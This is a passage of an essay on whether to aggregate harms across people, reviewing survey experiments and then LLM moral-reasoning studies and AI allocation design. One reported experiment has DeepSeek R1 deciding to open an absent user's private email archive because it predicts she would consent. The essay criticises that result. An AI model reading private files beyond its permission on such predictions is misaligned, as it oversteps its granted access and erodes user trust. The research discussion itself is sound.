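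Perhaps these respondents were refusing to make a painful choice. In American surveys by Laura Damschroder and colleagues, which Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, 43% gave the groups equal priority when asked which would benefit more. Only 12% did so after a reminder that the group they didn't choose would go untreated. Another possible explanation is Taurek's argument that a bystander may do whatever someone at risk could permissibly do to save himself. On that view, one may treat either the paraplegia or the fatal disorder, and Luptakova and Voorhoeve think it could account for about a quarter of all responses to the paraplegia question. So although the public overwhelmingly would send the lifeboat to the five, a sizeable minority may agree with Taurek about unequal losses.

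### Headaches, coins and fingers

Kamm's sore throat case divides supporters of limited aggregation, because those who treat relevance as local would choose which of two people to save on the basis of a third person's sore throat. Kneer and Viehoff gave 109 people a version set in a jungle. Sally has one dose of antidote, and cobras have bitten two women on different paths. If she saves Ms Jones, she can also give Mr Jones an aspirin for a mild headache that would go away by itself in half an hour. Of those who read this version, 55% said Sally should toss a coin. Other participants read that Mr Jones would otherwise have a mild headache about once a week for the rest of his life. Only 22% of them chose the coin, while 67% said Sally should go to the Joneses.

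Kneer and Viehoff describe the judgement in favour of the coin as just as robust as the refusal to trade lives for minor harms. That seems too strong, since 55% is far from 94%. The weekly headache result is more informative. A supporter of global relevance would ignore the headache because it is much less serious than death, yet two thirds of participants let it settle who would live. People seem to think a benefit must reach a certain size to break a tie, and a larger size to outweigh a life.

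Voorhoeve's explanation of relevance did less well. He holds that a harm is irrelevant to a death if you would be morally required to bear it yourself to save a stranger's life. Kneer and Viehoff asked 138 people whether a hospital near a sawmill should save one patient with a head injury or reattach many severed fingers, and 66% said that no number of fingers could justify letting the patient die. By Voorhoeve's test, these people should think that you must give up your own finger to save a life. But when Kneer and Viehoff asked what they would have to sacrifice to rescue someone from a burning building, 41% of them named a limit below the loss of a finger. Among participants who would trade the life for enough fingers, 60% did. Voorhoeve would predict a difference in this direction, so the two judgements may be connected, but only loosely. As Kneer and Viehoff acknowledge, his claim is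 about which sacrifices morality really requires, and people could be wrong about that.

### The best compromise

These researchers all wrote their cases by hand, and a writer who favours a theory may choose cases that suit it. Moore and colleagues generated theirs by computer. Each scenario has three equal groups of people and three health proposals, which might shorten waiting times, cut travel, reduce costs or add years of life. In one set, each group gained 1, 51 or 101 units from each proposal. Choosing the largest sum and choosing the largest Nash product led to different proposals in 162 of the 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8%. When the gains could be any whole number from 1 to 101, the two rules led to different proposals about 17% of the time.

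American participants then chose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers, and others also saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, or both. Each format produced 216 responses to scenarios on which the rules disagreed. Participants picked the Nash option 116 times without a chart and between 145 and 165 times with one or both charts. They picked the sum option between 24 and 38 times. They preferred the Nash option even when the only chart they saw was the bar chart, which was designed to make the sum easy to see.

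This looks like a clear victory for contractualism over utilitarianism, but the numbers allow a simpler explanation. Ties aside, the two rules can disagree about gains of 1, 51 and 101 in only one way:

| Proposal | Gains of the three groups | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Largest Nash product | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The Nash option is therefore always the one that treats everyone equally. People who simply like equality would choose it, and so would people who want the worst-off group to do as well as possible. Moore and colleagues also report a strong preference for the Nash product over the highest minimum, but those two rules never conflict outright on these three values, so these scenarios can't support that finding. The choices also don't support the individualist restriction. The group with 1 would gain 50 from the equal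 proposal, and each of the others would lose 50, so the complaints are the same size. The reason to favour the equal proposal is how little the first group would otherwise have, and Parfit would accept that reason while still adding up gains.

The word "compromise" may also have steered people towards the middle option. *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021) found that people who combine other people's rankings tend to give extra weight to compromise options, and that few simply follow the majority. Some of Moore's participants seem to have struggled with the arithmetic too. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 56 of 132 responses picked it without a chart, while guessing would produce 44. With charts, between 85 and 100 did.

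Moore and colleagues also checked how often the rules disagree in three existing datasets. Adding and multiplying rarely gave different answers in any of them. The rules disagreed in 1.0% of cases from NLPositionality (3 of 291) and 0.7% of the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine (89 of 12,600). For Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of values that count for and against everyday acts, their table gives 15%, but the counts beside it (1,521 of 98,694) work out to 1.5%.

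The study also tested a 2023 version of GPT-4. Like the human participants, it chose the Nash option when the rules disagreed, and it did so more consistently than they did. But when the rules agreed in the scenarios with three values, it did better than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the Nash product.

### Behind the veil

Harsanyi and Rawls argued about what people would choose without knowing who they were. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, asked people to make such a choice. In the bridge case, participants imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people and said what they would want for their own sake. Pushing the man would give them a 5/6 chance of living, compared with 1/6 for not pushing. When the participants then judged the ordinary version, more of them approved of pushing than in a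 control group that had skipped the exercise. The exercise had similar effects on judgments about a medical dilemma, a choice between charities and a policy for self-driving cars.

One experiment with 735 people tested whether reasoning about probabilities was enough to produce the effect. Participants considered a car that could either kill its passenger or hit nine pedestrians. Some imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, which made them equally likely to be any of the ten people. Others imagined a 9 in 10 chance. The first group later gave more utilitarian answers, which suggests that impartiality matters as well as reasoning about probabilities.

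Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that these findings support consequentialism. A contractualist can reply that the exercise gives people equal odds and tells them to act in their own interest, so it reproduces Harsanyi's choice and predictably favours his conclusion. The fact that people take the gamble and then stand by it doesn't answer Scanlon's objection to that choice, because it still doesn't justify the result to the person who loses.

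*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a problem that hospitals faced at the time. A doctor has one ventilator left and two patients who need it, a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whoever gets it will live to 80. In a study of 414 Americans, 66% of those who had done the veil-of-ignorance exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of those who had not. In an exact replication with 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%.

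The change came from older participants. Among those aged 60 or over, approval rose from 33% to 62%, though only 37 people of that age had done the exercise. Among those under 31, it barely changed, from 66% to 62%. This is good evidence that the exercise reduces self-serving bias, but not evidence for utilitarianism over contractualism, because the two theories agree about this case. The younger patient stands to lose 55 years and the older one 15, and dying at 25 is worse than dying at 65. Adding up the years, comparing the two patients' losses and giving priority to the worse off therefore all favour the younger patient. Only the rule of first come, first served favours the older one.

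A later series of experiments at Google DeepMind seems to point in the opposite direction. According to PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), participants who expected harvests of very different sizes chose whether an AI system should follow the principle of helping the worst-off or of maximising the total. In all five studies, people who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* justifies asking about principles instead of single cases on the grounds that the public can understand and assess a principle more easily than a large set of individual choices.

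These results are compatible. In the bridge case, everyone who loses dies, so priority for the worse off gives little guidance and people go by their odds of survival. In the harvest experiments, some people start out far behind, so there is a worst-off group to help. The results do show that a veil doesn't by itself make people utilitarians. Experiments without AI also differ. Moore and colleagues cite work by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred the highest total to the highest minimum.

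Details of the procedure can also affect the results. Bruno (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, compared veils modelled on Rawls and Harsanyi in dilemmas about self-driving cars, and found that the veil's effect seemed to depend on the order in which participants received information. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, hold that such experiments can provide evidence for a moral judgement if the veil is effective and robust. It is hard to call the veil robust if its effect depends on the order of information.

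### Can people think about a million headaches?

Utilitarians have a general reason to distrust the answers of the 94% who refused to trade deaths for cysts. John Broome and Parfit have warned against relying on intuitions about very large numbers. Someone who says that no number of cysts would be enough may mean only that no number she can imagine would be.

This worry is weaker than it looks, because on the utilitarian view it doesn't take an enormous number of small harms to outweigh a death. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe an ailment so slight that a year with it is worth 0.999 of a healthy year. Someone who has it from age 20 to 80 loses 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 healthy years, while someone who dies at 20 loses 60. So 1,000 cases balance one death, or 3,000 under a Norwegian proposal that gives extra weight to the worst off. Anyone who says that no number of such cases could outweigh a death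 has to hold that view even about a few thousand people, a number we can imagine.

A utilitarian might do better to say that people round a tiny harm down to zero, which would explain why they refuse the trade however many such harms are at stake. But this fits badly with the jungle case, where most people let a mild weekly headache decide between two lives. They evidently gave the headache some weight, though not enough to compete with a life. The utilitarian can reply that people notice the headache only once the lives balance each other, and none of these experiments rules that out.

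How researchers ask a question can also greatly change the answer. Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes a trolley experiment in which the odds that people would sacrifice one person to save five were nearly 20 times larger when the text spelled out every consequence of each option. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, reports six studies with 719 participants, which found that people can reverse their judgment of which of two acts is more moral when the question is asked differently. Like Kelman and Kreps, Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017) found in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* that people judge the two trolley cases differently when they consider them together.

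These effects are a good reason to ignore any single percentage from a trolley survey, but they cast less doubt on the contrast between grave and trivial harms. Ubel asked about benefits, Damschroder about choices, and Luptakova and Voorhoeve about advice to a health service. In all three surveys, people refused to trade far more often when the lesser harm was slight. In Damschroder's survey, for example, 827 Americans compared ten cases of quadriplegia with up to a million cases of something milder. Only 7% always put quadriplegia ahead of paraplegia, but 40% always put it ahead of paralysis in one foot. Because the contrast appeared in answers to such different questions, it is unlikely to be an accident of wording. It may not hold everywhere, though, since nearly all the participants came from the United States or Britain, and Kneer and Viehoff warn against assuming that other societies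 would agree.

### Truth and legitimacy

Even if people everywhere drew the contrast, a utilitarian could say that they were all making the same mistake, and surveys can't refute her. Surveys are more useful against the narrower suspicion that philosophers call a verdict intuitive because their theory requires it. Kneer and Viehoff found no link between how much philosophy people had studied and how often they answered "no number". So the refusal to trade lives for cysts probably isn't just a product of contractualist training.

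These survey results support contractualism less than contractualists might hope. Contractualism depends on what people could reasonably reject, but a survey records only what they do reject, and the researchers mostly didn't ask about their reasons. Most participants also answered within a few minutes and never heard an objection. Utilitarians can accept that the refusals are common and argue that each step in Norcross's chain is harder to give up than the common verdict on its conclusion.

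Popularity matters more directly for public policy. A health service spends public money and acts on the public's behalf, so even a correct principle may lack legitimacy if most citizens find it unacceptable. Luptakova and Voorhoeve note that the Netherlands already refuses to count very small health burdens against life-saving treatment, and that its officials justified this by appeal to public opinion without citing any evidence. The British results now provide some evidence. Standard cost-effectiveness analysis lets any harm outweigh a death if enough people suffer it. Only 12% of respondents answered in line with this, which also casts doubt on the method.

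But legitimacy can't simply mean following the survey. By that standard, officials would also have to take account of the many people who gave 100 cases of paraplegia the same priority as 100 deaths. Damschroder's results suggest that many of them would change their minds if someone reminded them that the other group would get no treatment. A government that wants principles acceptable to the public therefore has a reason to explain the choice and let people discuss it before counting their answers.

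## What difference would the choice make to an AI system's values?

A health official can discuss a hard case with colleagues before deciding whose treatment to fund. An AI system that allocates a public service may make thousands of such decisions a day, so its designers have to decide in advance whether it should add up different people's losses and, if so, which ones.

### One snowplough

Suppose an AI system dispatches a town's only snowplough. Edith lives on Hill Road and will die unless an ambulance can reach her this morning. If the plough goes to Hill Road, 2,000 commuters on Main Street will each arrive an hour late. Edith stands to lose 1,000 units of well-being, and each commuter stands to lose 1. For limited aggregation, assume that a claim is relevant if it is at least a fiftieth as strong as the strongest claim it competes with.

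- A system that adds compares 2,000 with 1,000 and clears Main Street.
- A system that uses pairwise comparison compares 1,000 with 1 and clears Hill Road.
- Under limited aggregation, a claim needs a strength of at least 1,000/50 = 20 to count against Edith's. The delays drop out, and the system clears Hill Road.

| Rule | What the system needs to know | What would change its decision |
|---|---|---|
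| Sum | Everyone's gains and losses on a common scale | Fewer than 1,000 commuters, or delays that cost less than 0.5 each |
| Pairwise comparison | The strongest individual objection to each option | A commuter who would lose more than 1,000 |
| Limited aggregation | Everyone's gains and losses, and a threshold of relevance | Delays that cost 20 or more each |

The sum is the most sensitive to small errors, because the system multiplies them by 2,000. If an hour's delay really lowers each commuter's well-being by 0.4, the commuters lose only 800 in total and Edith should come first. Pairwise comparison would give the same answer even if the designers had underestimated the harm of the delays a hundredfold. But a contractualist system also needs information that well-being figures leave out. If the town had promised to clear Main Street first, or if the system ranked neighbourhoods by race,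 people would have objections that don't depend on how late they are.

Designers who choose to add up losses have to accept that enough delays outweigh any death. Those who choose pairwise comparison have to accept that the plough would go to Edith even if she stood to lose only 2 units.

Limited aggregation avoids both results on this one morning, but software applies a policy every winter. Suppose emergencies like Edith's happen on five mornings a year. Over 40 years, each commuter who always waits loses 200 units. That is much less than 1,000, so pairwise comparison still favours the people in emergencies, but it is well above the threshold of 20. If the designers measure relevance by what each person loses under the policy over a lifetime, the delays now count, and the commuters' 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 units outweigh the 200,000 that 200 people lose by dying. The system therefore saves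 Edith if it applies the threshold to one morning, but lets her die if it applies the same threshold to the policy.

Under some versions of limited aggregation, adding an option can also change which of the other options wins, and this gives people a new way to cheat. Suppose 30 patients on a third road, Mill Lane, would miss operations, at a cost of 40 units each. If Edith's emergency stops the delays from counting, the plough goes to Mill Lane, by 1,200 to 1,000. Without Edith, the delays count again and Main Street wins, by 2,000 to 1,200. So someone who wants Mill Lane cleared could falsely report a dying woman on Hill Road. People can also lie to a system that adds up all the losses, but they would have to exaggerate the losses on their own road, where the plough driver might notice. The driver is less likely to discover a false report about Hill Road, because the plough never goes there.

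### An ideal bargain and its cheaper substitutes

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems act on the agreements that the people affected would reach, and approximate those agreements when working them out would take too many resources. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate with full information and unlimited time. Levine and colleagues suggest modelling the result as the option with the largest Nash product, which multiplies together everyone's gains compared with having no agreement.

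The cheaper methods replace some or all of the negotiation:

- **Simulated bargaining.** The system models each person's interests and works out what they would agree to.
- **Universalisation.** The system imagines everyone following a rule and considers whether the result would be acceptable.
- **Stored welfare weights.** The system adds up expected gains and losses, using weights that people have already agreed to give one another's welfare.
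- **Rules.** The system follows a norm that sums up past agreements, such as "don't open other people's files".

Actual negotiation, for instance in a citizens' assembly, remains an option for new and important questions. To choose a method, the system estimates the Nash product that each would lead to and subtracts a penalty for the resources it uses. Suppose following a rule has a penalty of 1 and an expected product of 20, while simulated bargaining has a penalty of 15 and an expected product of 30. The rule is better, by 19 to 15. If both products were ten times as large, simulated bargaining would be better, by 285 to 199.

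This formula is hard to take literally, because a computing bill and a product of gains have no common unit. The product is 100 if two people gain 10 each and 1,000 if a third person also gains 10, so the system would spend far more on the decision just because one more person was involved.

The ideal also has strange implications for the snowplough case. Whichever road the system clears, somebody gains nothing, so the product is zero either way. If the system can hold a lottery, the product is largest when Edith's chance is 1 in 2,001, no matter how much she stands to lose. If the 2,001 people had agreed on a rule before anyone knew who would need an ambulance, they would have chosen the utilitarian's answer, for the reason Harsanyi gave. The system could also reach that answer by using stored welfare weights and setting them equal, which Levine and colleagues suggest as a reasonable default.

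The contract that Levine and colleagues describe is closer to Gauthier's than to Scanlon's. Self-interested people join it because each expects to do better than under their best alternative. Scanlon would let Edith object even if she had nothing to offer the commuters. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the difference and think much of their framework would work with other aims, including finding principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

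### Would Chloe mind?

To illustrate the trade-off between effort and accuracy, Levine and colleagues tested four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers Hank money to do something to an absent neighbour's property. In an easy case, Hank would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the drains, while in a hard case he would get $1 million for replacing one flower with a plastic one.

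The main test used 240 stories about AI agents. In the 120 easy ones, breaking a rule would do serious harm for little benefit, and the correct answer was to keep it. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, and the correct answer was to break it. Each model answered under four prompts:

1. Give a yes or no answer.
2. Apply the most obvious rules.
3. Simulate a negotiation that maximises mutual benefit.
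4. Choose between rules and negotiation, using rules if the case is ordinary or the stakes are low.

All the prompts gave nearly perfect results on the easy cases. On the hard cases, rules used little text but often gave the wrong answer, while simulated bargaining used the most text and was nearly always right. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between and seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

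The models can evidently follow these instructions, but the experiment doesn't show that they reach better moral decisions by bargaining. Levine and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it produced mutual benefit, which the bargaining prompt told the models to look for.

In one hard case, an AI assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, who is unreachable. A $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security, including Chloe's, depend on the email. DeepSeek R1 left the archive alone under the first two prompts. Under the other two, it decided to open the archive, reasoning that Chloe would consent. Levine and colleagues count that as the right answer.

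A follower of Scanlon could easily disagree. The bargaining prompt instructs the model to assume that its answer needn't set a precedent, whereas Scanlon tests principles because people want to rely on them. Chloe might be glad the assistant opened her archive this time and still have good reason to reject a principle that lets software read private files whenever it predicts the owner would agree.

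### One person, one argument

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) stays closer to Scanlon's 1998 theory. It describes a system that builds arguments for and against an action from facts, rules and personal reasons. Each argument normally rests on one person's reason and appeals to a value, such as privacy. A number represents how strongly the person feels the action affects that value, and the system ignores reasons whose number is below a set limit. The strongest argument then wins, as in pairwise comparison.

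In their example, a household assistant knows that a man has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it is now talking to his partner. The smoker's privacy gives him a reason of strength 3 against disclosure. His partner has a reason of strength 2 in favour, because the information would help her make her own choices. The limit is 2, so both reasons count, and the assistant keeps the secret. It would do the same if ten relatives each had a reason of strength 2 to be told. In the snowplough case, Edith's argument would defeat each commuter's.

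The design also has the weaknesses of strict pairwise comparison. For example, it could not recommend that a lifeguard save five swimmers instead of one, because equally strong arguments defeat each other. The system also evaluates one action at a time, so it cannot directly consider the burdens a principle would place on people over many occasions. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that the link between an argument's strength and what someone could reasonably reject is only informal. They also warn that people could manipulate the numbers. For example, the partner could learn about the cigarette just by reporting a strength of 4.

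### The case for adding

A utilitarian can argue that AI systems have more reason than humans do to add up gains and losses across people, because they affect so many lives at once. Suppose a traffic system delays ten million drivers by one minute a day each. Together they lose about 19 years every day, but over 50 years no driver loses as much as two weeks. Under pairwise comparison, the system should impose all those delays if this would save one person from losing a month. That seems absurd, and a large automated system might actually face such a choice.

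Utilitarians often advise people to follow simple rules, arguing that people estimate consequences badly and favour themselves. A capable AI system might need such rules less. Adding up welfare also gives a single ranking of the outcomes, so a false report from Hill Road could not change the order of the other two roads.

Adding up benefits and harms, however, requires figures that are hard to get. Levine and colleagues point out that a utilitarian system might need extensive simulations and a great deal of information about people's preferences. If the designers underestimate the suffering of people who rarely complain, every copy of the system will repeat the mistake, and the people it harms may have no way to see the figures. A system that uses pairwise comparison can also underestimate one person's complaint, but it doesn't multiply small errors by the number of people affected.

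### The case for not choosing one theory

Designers could also build in neither theory. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind and one of Levine's co-authors, has argued for a broadly contractualist approach since 2020. As Levine and colleagues explain it, people who disagree about values should settle on principles for AI through a fair process, so that no group imposes its view on the rest.

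This form of contractualism is about who chooses the principles, and it doesn't require the AI system itself to reason like a contractualist. People might agree that a traffic system should add up delays and that a household assistant should not add up its owners' curiosity. They might also want a single system to change its rule with the circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) proposes a triage criterion that is closer to a sum when people are doing badly overall and gives more priority to the worst off when people are doing well overall.

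A designer might instead treat the choice of theory as a case of moral uncertainty and weight each theory by the probability that it is correct. Suppose she gives pairwise comparison a probability of 60% and the sum 40%. Pairwise comparison favours Hill Road by 1,000 − 1 = 999, and the sum favours Main Street by 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. If she treats these margins as comparable, Hill Road wins by 599 to 400. But only the sum's margin grows with the number of commuters, so Main Street wins once there are 2,499. Even if she gave the sum a probability of only 1%, about 100,000 commuters would be enough. This method therefore still allows trade-offs without limit. She could avoid that by following whichever theory she thinks more probable, but then her doubts would not affect the decision.

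In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 657 ambiguous dilemmas in the role of each of five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Scanlon's contractualism. In 218 of the dilemmas, the model consistently preferred opposite outcomes in at least two of the roles. The utilitarian and contractualist roles therefore gave consistently opposed answers in at most a third of the dilemmas. The true share of disagreements could be higher, because the count leaves out any role in which the model's preferred outcome changed when the question was reworded.

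Some evidence also suggests that models do better when they aren't limited to a single theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, gave six OpenAI models 100 moral questions. When the models reasoned in four prescribed steps, they got 60.8% right if they could draw on any theory, but only 53.4% if they had to keep to one. Without the prescribed steps, the restriction made almost no difference. The correct answers came from existing collections of moral judgements, so the result suggests that no single theory reproduces those judgements well, but it doesn't show that every such theory is false.

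An AI system that is free to combine theories may hold its judgements less firmly. Huang and colleagues also tried to talk two other models out of their judgements. The models changed their position in 88.3% of attempts when their reasoning had switched between theories, compared with 68.3% when it had kept to one. These figures come from only 40 pieces of reasoning, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

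In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) let three small models select from 37 grounds for moral judgement, including ethical theories and ways of handling uncertainty. This raised one model's average score and lowered those of the other two. After also training on their own successful answers, all three scored higher than at the start.

### Can models apply the theories?

Developers now put values into language models largely through written documents. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. In its constitutional method, as Levine and colleagues describe it, a model revises its answers using such a document, and further training rewards answers that fit it. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", a model learns to reason about written policies before it answers. Either kind of document could easily include an instruction to act only on principles that nobody could reasonably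 reject, but the instruction would achieve little if the model applied it badly.

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) tested this with 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories. Philosophers wrote criteria for good reasoning under the assigned theory, and another language model scored 14 models out of 100 on how well they met these criteria.

Huang and colleagues used a different test. They told GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 to use only one theory, and a scoring model divided 100 points among the five theories for each step of the reasoning.

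| Measure | Contractualism | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues: score for reasoning before the answer | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| Chiu and colleagues: score for the final answer | 73.1 | 76.0 |
| Huang and colleagues: points for the assigned theory | 49.2 | 76.5 |
| Huang and colleagues: steps in which the assigned theory came top | 82.7% | 95.8% |

The gaps that Chiu and colleagues found are small, and they may exist only because the contractualist scenarios were harder, since each theory had its own set. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reversed the usual order, with its visible reasoning scoring 41.3 for contractualism and 33.3 for utilitarianism.

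The 27-point gap in the other test is harder to dismiss. Part of it may come from the scoring, because a contractualist has to discuss how an action affects people, and a scorer could easily count that as utilitarian reasoning. But models also rarely kept to contractualism when they were free to choose. In 621 cases where one theory ranked first at every step, that theory was utilitarianism 197 times and contractualism 28 times. A designer who wants contractualist reasoning probably can't rely on a brief instruction to produce it.

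Telling a model to follow utilitarianism doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) told three small models to follow utilitarianism, Kantian-style duties or virtue ethics, then asked them about the same situation in different ways. The two answers contradicted each other in up to 78% of pairs, depending on the theory and the scenario.

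Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found similar instability in somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, such as a betrayal or an act of cruelty, and checked whether the answers fitted a consistent ranking. The answers did in 36 of 60 sets of choices, but in only 8 when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easier test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The models answered without reasoning first, so they might do better in normal use.

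Wasson and colleagues treat a consistent ranking as the minimum we should expect from a system that weighs moral values. That test is reasonable for the wrongs they studied but would be wrong for a system that allocates snowploughs. Comparing two roads at a time, a model that applied limited aggregation perfectly would prefer Mill Lane to Hill Road, Main Street to Mill Lane, and Hill Road to Main Street. An evaluator who looked only for cycles could not tell this principled cycle from confusion.

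When nobody specifies a theory, models may follow a rule that neither contractualism nor utilitarianism recommends. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on allocating scarce medical resources, and every model ranked justice above the other principles of medical ethics. They mostly treated justice as equal distribution and gave less attention to need. In the snowplough case, where the plough cannot clear both roads in time, equal treatment might mean tossing a coin. Edith would then have an even chance of dying to spare other people an hour's delay.
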